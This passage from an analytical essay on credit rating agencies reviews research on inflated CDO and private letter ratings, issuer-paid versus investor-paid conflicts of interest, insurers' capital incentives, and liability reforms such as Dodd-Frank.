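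Bae, Kang and Wang dispute the finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). Something about an industry might both attract Fitch and raise the ratings of companies in that industry, so that competition only appears to be the cause. When Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for industry influences that can't be observed directly, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

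Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for permanent differences between industries, and had also run a version using only the growth that could be predicted from Fitch's share in 1995. The disagreement is presumably about influences that change over time, which are harder to control for. If Bae, Kang and Wang are right about the level of ratings, the accusation that S&P and Moody's were pleasing clients becomes much weaker, because clients care about the level. But we would still need to explain why the ratings predicted defaults less well.

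The effect of competition may also depend on who pays the new competitor. Herpfer and Maturana cite work by Xia showing that investor-paid ratings can discipline the agencies that charge issuers. An investor-paid agency can't win issuers' business by giving generous ratings, and its own ratings can embarrass agencies that rate issuers too generously.

### Top grades that the agency's own model did not support

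The largest rating errors before 2008 were in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt divided into tranches. Many of these pools consisted of the lower tranches of mortgage deals, so banks were in effect dividing the same risk a second time.

An agency rating a CDO would run a model to calculate how large the AAA tranche could safely be, and its analysts could then approve a different size. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the two sizes for 916 CDOs, using data from one large agency, which later work identifies as S&P. They found that analysts often approved a larger AAA tranche than the model supported, and that the extra amount grew over time.

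In an earlier draft of the paper (Griffin and Tang 2009), 84% of the adjustments were upward, and AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. The deals that did worst in the model got the biggest adjustments, and those in the top fifth got almost none. For the lowest fifth, the model supported an AAA rating for an average of 42.6% of the deal, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%. On a $100 million deal like this, the bank could sell about $27 million more as AAA than the model supported.

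A second problem was that, before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own standard for AA, according to the published paper. Taking both problems into account, Griffin and Tang calculate that the average AAA tranche had only the protection the agency's rules required for a BBB.

Griffin and Tang could not explain the analysts' adjustments to the model's results by the deal managers' experience or by features such as insurance, either of which might have been a good reason to overrule the model. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later. If the analysts had been adding useful information, those deals should have done at least as well as the others.

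This is good evidence of rating inflation, because the agency's own calculations supported lower grades. It is weaker evidence that payment caused the inflation, because issuers paid for the ratings on all of these deals, so there is no group without that conflict of interest to compare them with. Analysts who were overconfident during a boom might have made similar adjustments.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes closer to isolating the motive by comparing two departments of one agency. The ratings division graded new deals and so had fees at stake, while the surveillance department monitored deals afterwards. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions, and the deals where it did so were more likely to be downgraded. Changes in the underlying assets between the two departments' reports did not explain the difference in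 assumptions. However, the departments also did different jobs, so commercial pressure was not the only difference between them.

### Shopping or catering?

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied 2,790 CDOs and found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single rating, even though investors accepted a lower interest rate on the tranches with two ratings. If shopping were the main cause of inflated ratings, those tranches should have defaulted less often.

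Issuers also had little opportunity to simply choose whichever agency gave the higher rating, since Moody's and S&P both rated 84.7%, by value, of the AAA CDO debt that either had rated.

The researchers could see each agency's assumptions for 716 of the deals. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would be linked differed by 57%. Even so, they usually approved AAA tranches of the same size. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P approved about 7% more than its own model allowed. In the reverse case, Moody's exceeded its own model by about 3.5%.

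The adjustments predicted later downgrades. If each agency had been treating its rival's opinion as useful information, the adjustments would have made the ratings more accurate. S&P later downgraded deals more when it had originally considered the assets riskier than Moody's did, so the agencies had apparently agreed on the grade while still disagreeing about the risk.

Griffin and colleagues also quote Eric Kolchinsky, a former team manager at Moody's who testified to the official inquiry into the crisis. He said he had been able to refuse only one questionable deal, and that the banker went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings. One former employee's account proves little about the whole industry, but the pressure he described is consistent with the data.

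Shopping may have mattered more in other parts of the market. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. They doubted that shopping had caused the collapse, because most tranches in their sample had two or three ratings. Their data stop before many of the later downgrades. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020) cites a study of mortgage securities in which single-rated tranches below AAA lost far more than those with several ratings. Shopping fits the losses on these lower tranches fairly well, while catering is the better explanation for AAA-rated CDOs.

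### Better treatment for larger clients

*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers to see whether large clients got better treatment. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' tranches than on similar tranches from small issuers. The prices of the large issuers' securities also fell further later.

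That is consistent with agencies inflating ratings for big clients, and it suggests that some investors suspected the inflation. But the evidence is indirect, because large issuers might have sold worse loans for reasons unrelated to their influence over the agencies, and we can't infer from an issuer's size how much business it gave to any one agency.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, measured that business directly by calculating how much structured finance work each issuer gave each agency each year. Between 1999 and 2011, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more work than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland divided its work about equally. If Bank of America had better loans or more skilled staff than other banks, its ratings should be higher at every agency. The test is whether its ratings were especially high at the agency it gave the most work.

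To compare whole deals, Efing and Hau converted each tranche's grade into the extra interest investors usually demanded for that grade, then averaged across the tranches. They also controlled for late payments on the underlying loans and for the protection built into each deal. When an agency did one standard deviation more business with an issuer, it rated the issuer's deal more favorably, by 41% of the sample average on this measure.

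The effect appeared at all three large agencies. It was stronger for complicated deals and during the boom, as the reputation models predict. But only 52 of the 672 deals in the main analysis were North American, so this is mostly evidence about Europe. An issuer may send more work to an agency whose methods happen to suit its products. In that case the high ratings would attract the business, and the agency wouldn't have changed its judgement to get it.

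The pressure on a rating agency to make a profit can change even when the same parties keep paying it. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2021) reviews work by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, who found that Moody's ratings of both corporate bonds and structured finance became more favourable relative to S&P's after Moody's went public in 2000.

### The case for honest error

Agencies had given better ratings to their most important clients. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening. An unforeseen fall in house prices would account for much of the damage, but it doesn't explain why those clients got better ratings.

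The agencies' models were also poor. Luo and Tang, of the University of Hong Kong, tested an alternative that included a hidden influence on many borrowers at once, which makes defaults cluster. With enough historical data, it would have reduced the amount of AAA-rated CDO debt by an average of 12%. That is close to the average effect of analysts' adjustments in Griffin and Tang's draft, though the two figures measure different things. Model error may have mattered about as much as analysts' discretion, and their effects could add up, since analysts made their adjustments on top of a model that was already too generous.

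Griffin argues that the wish to win business influenced the assumptions in the agencies' models. According to him, they assumed that defaults among the assets in a CDO were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.02, when data from before the crisis supported higher figures. The adjustments are easier to judge, because we can see the agency overruling its own calculation.

Mandel defends issuer-pays by pointing out that even the ratings from 2006 put risks in the right order. He combined the results that Moody's and S&P reported to the SEC:

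| Grade in 2006 | Mortgage securities that defaulted by 2016 | CDOs that defaulted by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Top grade | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

Investors who chose higher grades ran less risk, so the ratings were useful. But we can't tell from the table whether the ratings were inflated, because an agency that raised every grade by two notches would leave their order unchanged. The default rate was also very high. About one in five of the top-rated securities here failed within ten years, while Griffin puts the five-year default rate of AAA corporate bonds at about one in 1,000.

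*Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) presents a more serious challenge. It traces the payments on more than 140,000 mortgage securities without government backing. AAA securities issued up to 2008 had lost an average of only 2.3% by the end of 2013, and the AAA securities backed by subprime loans, made to borrowers with weak credit, did particularly well. The paper concludes that the misrating of AAA mortgage securities was "modest".

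A 2.3% loss can be consistent with a default rate of 22%, because a security may default and still repay most of what it owes. In the earlier tranche example, a $25 million loss on the pool cost the senior investors $5 million of their $80 million. Their tranche would count as a default, but they would lose only about 6% of their money. Most of the actual losses also came from a small share of the securities.

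Ospina and Uhlig accept that the losses were far larger than anyone should expect from AAA securities. They also leave out CDOs, noting general agreement that CDO losses were large and that the agencies may have misjudged the risk. Their results are a good reason to doubt that inflated ratings on ordinary mortgage securities caused the crisis by themselves, but have much less bearing on Griffin and Tang's findings, which concern CDOs.

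Evidence from corporate bonds is also favourable to the agencies. *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* (Weidner, 2022) describes a study in *Management Science* by Bonsall, Karl Muller and colleagues. They studied 537 companies between 2003 and 2015, focusing on the part of each rating that came from analysts' discretion rather than measurable financial results. Ratings were more accurate and timely for riskier companies, and agencies were much less likely to have misrated the risky companies that later went bankrupt.

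The researchers attribute this to agencies taking more care when a mistake would be conspicuous. The finding supports the agencies' claim that reputation matters to them, but it also fits the catering model, in which the temptation is greater with safer companies. Bonsall says the results don't rule out misrating under issuer-pays.

This is harder to reconcile with the 1970s, when S&P raised its grades for bonds of lower credit quality. But companies close to bankruptcy were presumably rare among those selling new bonds then, so a "lower-quality" bond may have been fairly safe by the standards of the later study.

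### Which comparisons isolate payment

Jiang and colleagues, like Bonsall, compared ratings from before and after an agency began to charge issuers. They provide the best evidence that the issuer-pays model itself raises ratings, but they can't show that the higher ratings were wrong, and Bonsall's results suggest that at least some were better informed. Baghai and Becker have stronger evidence of unwarranted ratings, because the clients that paid more also defaulted more often, but they studied extra payments to agencies that issuers already paid. Herpfer and Maturana show that agencies take a client's costs into account, and Efing and Hau show that good customers get better ratings. Both results are consistent with agencies catering to their clients, but neither study includes an agency that investors paid.

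The CDO studies mainly show that ratings were too high, often by the agency's own standards. The two that compare departments and rival agencies also suggest that business pressure was one reason. Griffin, who co-wrote all of these CDO studies, says in his review that most research on the crisis lacks a strong way to establish cause. He also discloses that he and a firm he owns have consulted for the US Justice Department and others on related matters, so he isn't a disinterested judge of the agencies' blame.

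In the studies that best isolate payment, ratings rose by only a fraction of a grade, but the average AAA tranche in Griffin and Tang's sample had only as much protection against losses as a BBB rating requires, which is eight notches lower. Payment could have had a much larger effect on CDOs, since they were complicated and a few banks supplied much of the business. Bad models and mistaken beliefs about house prices could also explain much of the gap. We can't tell from the history of CDO ratings how much each contributed, because all three large agencies were already charging issuers by the time the market grew.

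## When the investor pays and wants a high rating

If issuers who pay get higher ratings, one remedy is to have investors pay instead, as they did before the 1970s. Investors often want accurate ratings because they lose money when a rating is too high. But an investor can also have good reasons to want a high rating whether or not it is accurate.

Suppose an insurer owns $10 million of a company's bonds. A higher rating would let it hold less capital against them. The insurer also has a reason to oppose a downgrade, which would reduce the bonds' price. *Ratings Reform* (2014) cites investors' dislike of downgrades as one reason conflicts of interest are so hard to remove. Or the insurer's manager may simply believe that the company is sound and trust an agency more when it agrees with her, as a user may trust an AI assistant more when it agrees with him.

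These motives should affect ratings differently. The desire for capital relief should raise grades, mainly near the cutoffs where the rules change, and never lower them. An investor's position can bias a rating in either direction, since some investors bet that a bond will fall. An investor who simply believes a bond deserves a high grade should change their mind when shown better evidence, but one who wants capital relief may already suspect that the bond doesn't deserve it and want the high grade anyway.

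### Egan-Jones and its clients' positions

Most of the evidence on investor-paid ratings concerns Egan-Jones, a small agency in Pennsylvania that sold its ratings to investors. In January 2013 the firm and its founder, Sean Egan, settled charges with the SEC. The main finding concerned the firm's claims about its experience, not bias. According to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013), the firm had claimed in 2008 to have rated asset-backed and government securities since 1995, when it had issued no such ratings. It lost official recognition as a rater of those two kinds of securities for at least 18 months. The firm and Egan also agreed to a $30,000 penalty, according to SEC Actions' *Ratings Company, Founder Settle with SEC*, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

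Egan-Jones had told the SEC that it didn't know whether its subscribers held long positions in particular securities, which gain if the price rises, or short positions, which gain if it falls. In fact, its staff knew some clients' positions, and in at least three cases the information reached Egan, who was also the main analyst, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*. An agency that knows its clients' positions can favour them, but these findings don't show that Egan-Jones changed a rating for anyone.

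In *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020), Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, who wrote that account, report an experiment that tested whether such knowledge affects ratings. Graduate business students played analysts. Each saw a rating model's output and rated two companies, one that the model placed above investment grade and one below. For some students the agency's important client had a long position in the companies, and for others a short one. The researchers also varied whether the companies' other investors were sophisticated.

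Students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ratings when the client was short. For both the safer and the riskier company, the bias was smaller when the other investors were sophisticated and so more likely to scrutinise the rating. Since the researchers chose the positions, differences between the companies can't explain the result. But the students had no career or reputation at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size among real analysts.

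Bonsall, Gillette and colleagues (2024), in *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings*, found a similar tendency in real ratings. When more of Egan-Jones's clients held a company's securities, the agency rated that company more optimistically and less accurately, and downgraded it later. They conclude that Egan-Jones was protecting its subscription income by letting clients buy riskier bonds with higher expected returns.

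The ratings could also influence what clients hold. If clients buy what Egan-Jones rates highly, they'll buy most where it has been too optimistic, and its honest mistakes will collect in their portfolios. The agency and its clients may also share a mistaken belief about a company. The late downgrades are consistent with a wish to protect clients, but an agency that had honestly overrated a company would also be slow to downgrade it.

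### Higher grades for bonds with higher yields

Capital relief is easier to test for, because the rules specify exactly when a better rating reduces the capital an insurer needs. If an insurer's bond has two ratings, the lower one determines its capital charge, and if it has three or more, the second lowest does. Suppose Moody's rates a bond BB-plus and S&P rates it BBB-minus. Under the rules of the mid-2010s, the BB-plus meant the insurer needed about $4.60 of capital for every $100 of the bond. If Egan-Jones then adds a BBB-minus, the second-lowest rating becomes BBB-minus and the charge falls to $1.30. On a $10 million holding, the third rating reduces the capital needed by $330,000.

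In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) used corporate bonds from 2013 to 2015 to test whether Egan-Jones catered to this demand. He sorted the bonds in each capital category into four groups by yield. A higher yield within a category usually means that investors see more risk, so an honest agency should grade those bonds the same or lower.

Fazeli found the opposite. Among bonds rated from AAA down to BB-minus, the odds of a better grade from Egan-Jones were about 2.8 times as high for the highest-yielding quarter as for the lowest-yielding quarter, after he allowed for the companies' finances and the bonds' features. The margin of error runs from almost no difference to about eightfold. Moody's grades showed no such pattern. In a later summary, Fazeli adds that the difference between the agencies was larger where a better grade could move a bond into a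 category with a lower capital requirement. Egan-Jones may have sincerely believed that the market undervalued some bonds, but it would be odd for its optimism to be greatest where a better grade reduced the capital its clients had to hold.

An earlier study of Egan-Jones by Bruno and colleagues, which Fazeli cites, is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The agency's ratings had no regulatory value until the SEC recognised it in December 2007, yet the study found no material change in their quality afterwards. It also found that Egan-Jones responded faster than Moody's to changes in the economy. Fazeli answers that the study was mostly about how fast and how evenly the agency reacted to news. That is a fair point, since an agency can react quickly and still favour some bonds.

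Comparisons of overall accuracy don't favour either way of paying. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's corporate ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, yet the two differ more than a simple rule about payment would predict.

### Private letter ratings and who pays for them

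A much larger market for unpublished ratings has grown since then. Agencies show these private letter ratings only to the issuer and selected investors, but regulators accept them when setting how much capital an insurer must hold. US life insurers' holdings of privately rated debt grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor's *Study Says Life Insurers May Need $4.5B More Capital*. Most of the ratings come from Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS.

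Accounts differ on who pays for private ratings, but evidently both investors and issuers do, in unknown proportions. *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Drexler and Polacek (2026), describes them as ratings that only "the paying investor" sees. The agencies describe a wider range of customers. KBRA's *Private Credit* refers to an "engaging entity", meaning whoever hired the agency, and KBRA discloses that it receives fees from issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters. Egan-Jones now advertises ratings of private deals to institutions on the issuer's side, those "seeking to raise capital", and gives them free provisional feedback while they structure a deal.

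The buyer and seller may also belong to the same group. Asset managers such as Apollo, Blackstone and KKR have life insurance affiliates, and these insurers tend to use private ratings much more than other insurers do. If a group arranges a loan and its own insurer buys it, it hardly matters which of the group's companies pays the agency. Private letter ratings are therefore a poor test of investor payment by itself, though they are useful for seeing what happens when the buyer wants a high rating as much as the seller does. Egan-Jones's subscription business is a better test of investor payment.

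### Why insurers wanted private ratings

Users say they choose private ratings to keep sensitive business information confidential. Critics suspect that users choose them because the grades are lenient. A change in the capital rules helps distinguish between the two explanations.

Until 2021 the rules sorted bonds into six broad categories. An insurer needed 39 cents of capital per $100 for any bond from AAA to A-minus, so it could earn more interest by buying the riskiest bonds in that range without holding extra capital. The 2021 reform introduced 20 steps, which cut the capital requirement for AAA to 16 cents and raised it for A-minus to $1.02. Insurers that had bought many of the riskiest bonds in each old category now faced the largest increases. This gave them more need for better grades than other insurers had, but no more need for confidentiality.

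These insurers bought more privately rated debt than others did. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that when an insurer was one standard deviation more exposed to the reform, the privately rated share of its bonds rose by an extra 0.77 percentage points, compared with an average share of only 1.57% before the reform. The increase was largest among insurers short of capital. It did not extend to privately placed bonds with public ratings, so the insurers seem to have wanted the private rating rather than private debt in general. Drexler and Polacek found a similar response among large insurers as early as 2018, after regulators had announced the new charges.

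Most of the market's growth has causes other than the reform. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024 the reform had added about $33 billion to the demand for privately placed debt with private ratings, equal to about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers held. This estimate would miss any demand from insurers seeking capital relief under the old rules.

### The regulators' review of 109 securities

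The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, has an office that grades some securities. In 2024 its analysts reported on 109 securities that had moved from the office's grade to a private letter rating. About 97% got a better grade, and the average improvement was 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). According to The DESK's *Ratings agencies spar in private ratings legitimacy debacle*, small agencies' ratings were 3.01 notches higher than the office's, large agencies' were 1.9 notches higher, and 17 of the securities rose from junk to investment grade.

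KBRA objects that insurers held 8,152 privately rated securities, so the review's sample of 109 covered only about one in 75. That would be enough if the sample were typical, but it probably isn't, because an insurer that already has an official grade has little reason to replace it with a worse one. Suppose both graders are honest and unbiased, their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2.4 notches, and insurers switch only when the private grade is higher. Even so, the average improvement among the securities that switch would be about 2.7 notches, though errors that large would themselves be worrying. The review shows that insurers gain from choosing their grader, but it doesn't establish that a typical private rating is nearly three notches too high.

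In a notice dated 15 May 2025, the NAIC withdrew the report "to undergo further editorial work" (NAIC, 2025). It said that people could misconstrue or misuse the information, but did not say that the figures were wrong. By June 2026 it had not published a revision. Fitch, which also sells private ratings, had meanwhile used the figures against its smaller competitors. KBRA, which like Fitch has money at stake, accused it of trying to win market share.

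### What happened to the bonds afterwards

Three studies from 2026 avoid the problem of the 109 securities by using far more data. *Rating Without Market Discipline*, by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi, compares later losses. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. That difference equals two to three notches, so a private BBB was about as risky as a public BB-plus or BB. Loss rates were below 1%, but the economy had been fairly calm.

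Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company had issued in the same quarter. Those with private ratings had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower, which would let an insurer hold $1.9 million less capital against $100 million of bonds. The researchers allowed for differences such as collateral, which privately rated bonds more often have and which would justify a better grade. They also found that a bond's capital charge fell when the bond moved from a public to a private rating. Privately rated bonds paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, whereas one would expect safer debt to pay less.

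However, investors also want higher yields on illiquid bonds, which are hard to sell quickly without cutting the price. Drexler and Polacek tried to separate this effect from default risk and found that privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than comparable bonds with the same public grade. Yields on publicly rated A-minus and BBB-minus bonds differed by 1.20 points, so this looks like three notches of extra risk.

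They then looked at defaults from 2021 to 2025. Privately rated bonds defaulted about 0.5 percentage points more often, close to the historical difference between BBB and BBB-minus, which are one notch apart. Publicly rated bonds at those two grades differ in yield by 0.57 points. Selling an insurer-held issue cost about another 0.47 points in yield if its rating was private rather than public. Together these account for 1.04 of the 1.26 points, and illiquidity alone may explain more than a third of the apparent inflation. The sum is rough, and Drexler and Polacek suspect that some of the illiquidity comes from buyers' distrust of private ratings.

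The extra yield, which averaged 1.26 points, also varied widely by type of security. It was 2.22 points for publicly issued bonds with private ratings but only 0.59 points for private placements, which made up about half of the privately rated securities in the sample. By the same yardstick, 0.59 points is roughly one and a half notches.

Once Drexler and Polacek controlled for yield, whether a bond had a private rating added almost nothing to a prediction of default. Buyers had evidently noticed the extra risk and demanded higher yields for it. Insurers therefore can't be accepting these ratings mainly because they believe them, and better disclosure to buyers would not remove the demand. Earlier studies, such as one by Jiang and colleagues, found investor-paid ratings stricter, but they looked at investors who wanted information. Drexler and Polacek point out that insurers seeking capital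 relief want high ratings instead.

### Which of KBRA's objections survive

Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for KBRA, published seven objections to the study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi. Several concern its measure of loss, which is an accounting write-down by the insurer. A write-down is not a default, and the study counts a write-down of one dollar the same as one of several million. They also object that the study uses rare events to estimate how many notches the ratings are inflated by, and that it relies on a small group of bonds with both kinds of rating to argue that private ratings lack market discipline.

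The other two studies partly address these objections. Drexler and Polacek used defaults and yields instead of write-downs, and Gschossmann and colleagues compared capital charges, so the case for some inflation no longer depends on one accounting measure. But rare events are still a problem, because Drexler and Polacek counted only 64 defaults among privately rated securities. They also counted a bond as defaulted when its regulatory grade fell to the lowest category. That grade usually comes from the agency, so a lenient agency could make defaults among the bonds it rates look rarer. The objection about the size of losses also still applies, because default rates don't show how much bondholders get back.

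Li, Oh and Ricciardi lowered every private rating by two notches and estimated that insurers need $4 billion to $4.5 billion more capital. Cox and colleagues reply that the study's strongest results come from junk bonds, which make up only about a tenth of privately rated holdings. But in Drexler and Polacek's sample, privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted at 0.43% a year, against 0.09% for publicly rated ones, while the two rates were about equal among junk bonds. This weakens KBRA's suggestion that the problem is confined to junk. Still, because the two studies disagree about which bonds have inflated ratings, it would be rash to apply the same correction to all of them.

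Cox and colleagues have a stronger case about who is to blame. The data do not identify the agency behind each rating, so nobody can tell from them whether KBRA's own ratings are inflated. The study's figures on analysts' experience, taken from an outside database, don't show this either. As evidence in its defence, KBRA cites the similar stability of its private and public ratings, but Li, Oh and Ricciardi treat rare downgrades among private ratings as a possible sign of laxity.

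KBRA is also right that the $4 billion shortfall is small for the industry as a whole, about 0.5% of life insurers' capital by its calculation. But some insurers are much more exposed. An insurer with twice the average share of privately rated bonds would have about twice the shortfall relative to its size, if its ratings were equally inflated.

### What insurance regulators have changed

Regulators have mostly asked for more information, in steps listed by Drexler and Polacek. From 2019, insurers had to show regulators proof of each private rating on newer securities, updated at least once a year. From 2022 they also had to file a report explaining the agency's reasoning, and since 2024 a security without that report may be treated like a CCC bond, with a capital charge of 23.8%. Even so, a "very large number" of private ratings lacked the required report at the end of one recent year, according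 to NAIC (2025). The regulators then set a deadline of 90 days after any annual update or change in a rating.

These requirements may have had some effect. In Drexler and Polacek's data, the link between an insurer's exposure to the 2021 reform and its use of private ratings peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. But Gschossmann and colleagues, whose estimates run to the end of 2024, found that insurers' response to the reform was still growing, so it is too early to conclude that the reports ended the practice.

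A stronger power lets NAIC staff challenge a rating they consider too optimistic. Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* reports that a committee approved it in August 2024, with a start date of January 2026. Drexler and Polacek write that it took effect then, but KBRA said in June 2026 that regulators had delayed it. The NAIC is also designing a process for testing the agencies themselves, and could bar those with persistent problems.

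Staff who challenge a rating may compare the bond's yield with yields on similarly graded bonds. This comparison is useful evidence if yields predict defaults as well as Drexler and Polacek found and the staff allow for illiquidity. But staff can ask to set a rating aside only if it differs from their own view by at least three notches, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *NAIC 2024 Summer National Meeting*. Most estimates of average rating inflation are between one and three notches, so many inflated ratings would remain in use.

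## Liability, disclosure and reduced reliance on ratings

Congress kept the issuer-pays model after the 2008 crisis, but the Dodd-Frank financial reform act of July 2010 made rating agencies easier to sue, required them to publish more about their work, and told federal regulators to stop using ratings in their rules. *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* (Manns, 2013) describes the Act as promising to cure the agencies' shortcomings by combining these measures with stricter public oversight.

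### Ratings as opinions

Rating agencies had long argued in American courts that their ratings were opinions, protected as free speech by the First Amendment. To overcome this defence, an investor had to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. Most lawsuits failed before trial.

The defence had begun to weaken before Congress acted. *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against the Credit Rating Agencies* (Zhou and Kumar, 2012) explains that agencies had shown many structured finance ratings only to small groups of investors, and that several courts ruled that such ratings were not a matter of public concern. But investors still had to show that the agency knowingly misled them, that they reasonably relied on the rating, and that the rating contributed to their loss. An insurer that doubted a rating but bought the bond for its capital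 treatment would have trouble showing reasonable reliance.

In theory, liability discourages catering. In the earlier example, an agency inflated a rating for a $1 million fee because its 4% chance of exposure meant an expected loss of only $800,000. If exposure also brought $10 million in damages, the expected loss would be $1.2 million and the agency would do better to stay honest. This works only if courts can tell a dishonest rating from an honest one that turned out wrong. If they can't, an honest agency also risks paying damages whenever it gives a high rating, and it can reduce that risk by giving lower ones.

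### A lower bar for investors' lawsuits

Dodd-Frank lets an investor suing a rating agency for securities fraud plead the required state of mind by alleging, with supporting facts, that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security reasonably or to verify the facts with an independent source. If analysts sincerely believed that a pool of mortgages was sound but never checked the loan data, their sincerity is now a much weaker defence than it was before the change.

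An investor whose case survives the early stages can demand the agency's internal emails, which may be more damaging than the original complaint. But *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) concludes that lawsuits still hadn't made the agencies accountable, partly because the agencies kept claiming that ratings are protected speech. The new standard is in force, but if it changed ratings, it did so mainly through the threat of lawsuits.

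### How the agencies avoided expert liability

A company that sells securities to the public must file a registration statement describing them. If an expert such as an auditor consents to having its work included, investors can sue the expert over material misstatements without proving intent. SEC Rule 436(g) exempted the officially recognised rating agencies from this liability. In October 2009 the SEC asked for comments on dropping the exemption, and Dodd-Frank later repealed it with immediate effect.

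The agencies responded by refusing consent. This hardly affected ordinary corporate bonds, because the issuer could leave the rating out of its documents and investors could look it up elsewhere. But as the law firm Paul, Weiss explained to clients at the time, SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose ratings. These issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent.

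S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from such documents, which derailed a sale of bonds backed by Ford car loans, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. On 22 July 2010, the day after the Act became law, SEC staff sent Ford's finance company a "no-action" letter, promising not to seek enforcement if the company omitted the ratings. The promise was to last six months, but the SEC extended it indefinitely in November, as Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit “No Action” Letter* reports. It was still in force in January 2022, when ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw it in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit*.

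In a 2011 letter to the SEC, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office argued that expert liability would give agencies "a duty of competence" and that the SEC was undermining Congress. Partnoy agrees, and adds that nobody knows what would have happened if the SEC had held firm. The market might have shrunk, or one agency might have consented even though the others refused.

Even an honest agency might have refused, because it earns a small fraction of a deal's value and would have risked being sued for investors' losses on the whole deal. So the refusal is not enough to support his further inference that agencies sell access to regulated buyers instead of information. Auditors do accept this liability, but they mostly vouch for past accounts, while a rating is a forecast. Congress repealed the exemption, but the agencies never faced the liability in practice.

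### Settlements and judgments

The agencies made their largest payments to settle government lawsuits over the inflated ratings of the boom. S&P settled with the Justice Department and a group of states for $1.375 billion in February 2015. According to Baghai and Becker, the government alleged that S&P's relationships with the investment banks had influenced its ratings. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for about $864 million.

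These were large sums even for such profitable firms. Baghai and Becker report that Moody's took in $2.4 billion from ratings in 2014, so its settlement was more than a third of a year's ratings revenue. But the payments came about a decade after the ratings, when many of the people who had earned bonuses on those deals had presumably moved on. Dodd-Frank also had little to do with the payments, since the government sued S&P under a 1989 law on fraud affecting banks. The leniency that Herpfer and Maturana found in downgrades did not fade afterwards either.

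An Australian court went further than American ones. A group of local councils had bought notes that S&P rated AAA and lost most of their money within about two years. In 2012 the Federal Court held S&P liable, along with the bank that created the notes and the firm that sold them, and an appeal court upheld the judgment in 2014. *Liability of credit rating agencies* (De Bruyne, 2016) discusses the case, known as Bathurst. The councils had no contract with S&P and did not have to show that it had lied. They won partly on negligence, because S&P had taken a crucial estimate of market volatility from the bank instead of making its own.

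The European Union adopted a liability rule, Article 35a, in 2013. An investor or issuer can claim damages if an agency broke one of a list of regulatory duties, intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach affected the rating. Investors must also show that they reasonably relied on the rating. National law defines gross negligence and causation, so the same claim might succeed in one country and fail in another. *Credit rating agency liability in Europe* (Verheij, 2021) examines this mixture of European and national law. The rule has produced few cases, so any effect on ratings has probably come from the threat of lawsuits alone.

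### Did Dodd-Frank make agencies accurate or merely cautious?

The best-known study of the Act's effects is *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015). It compares 18,606 corporate bond rating announcements from January 2006 to July 2010 with 8,019 from then until May 2012, excluding financial companies.

The threat of penalties could have affected ratings in two ways. If it made the agencies more careful, ratings should have become more accurate and investors should have learned more from downgrades. But an agency may be sued if a bond it rated investment grade defaults, and is unlikely to be sued if a bond it rated junk is repaid. Agencies might therefore have lowered their ratings whatever their analysts believed, in which case investors would have learned less from downgrades.

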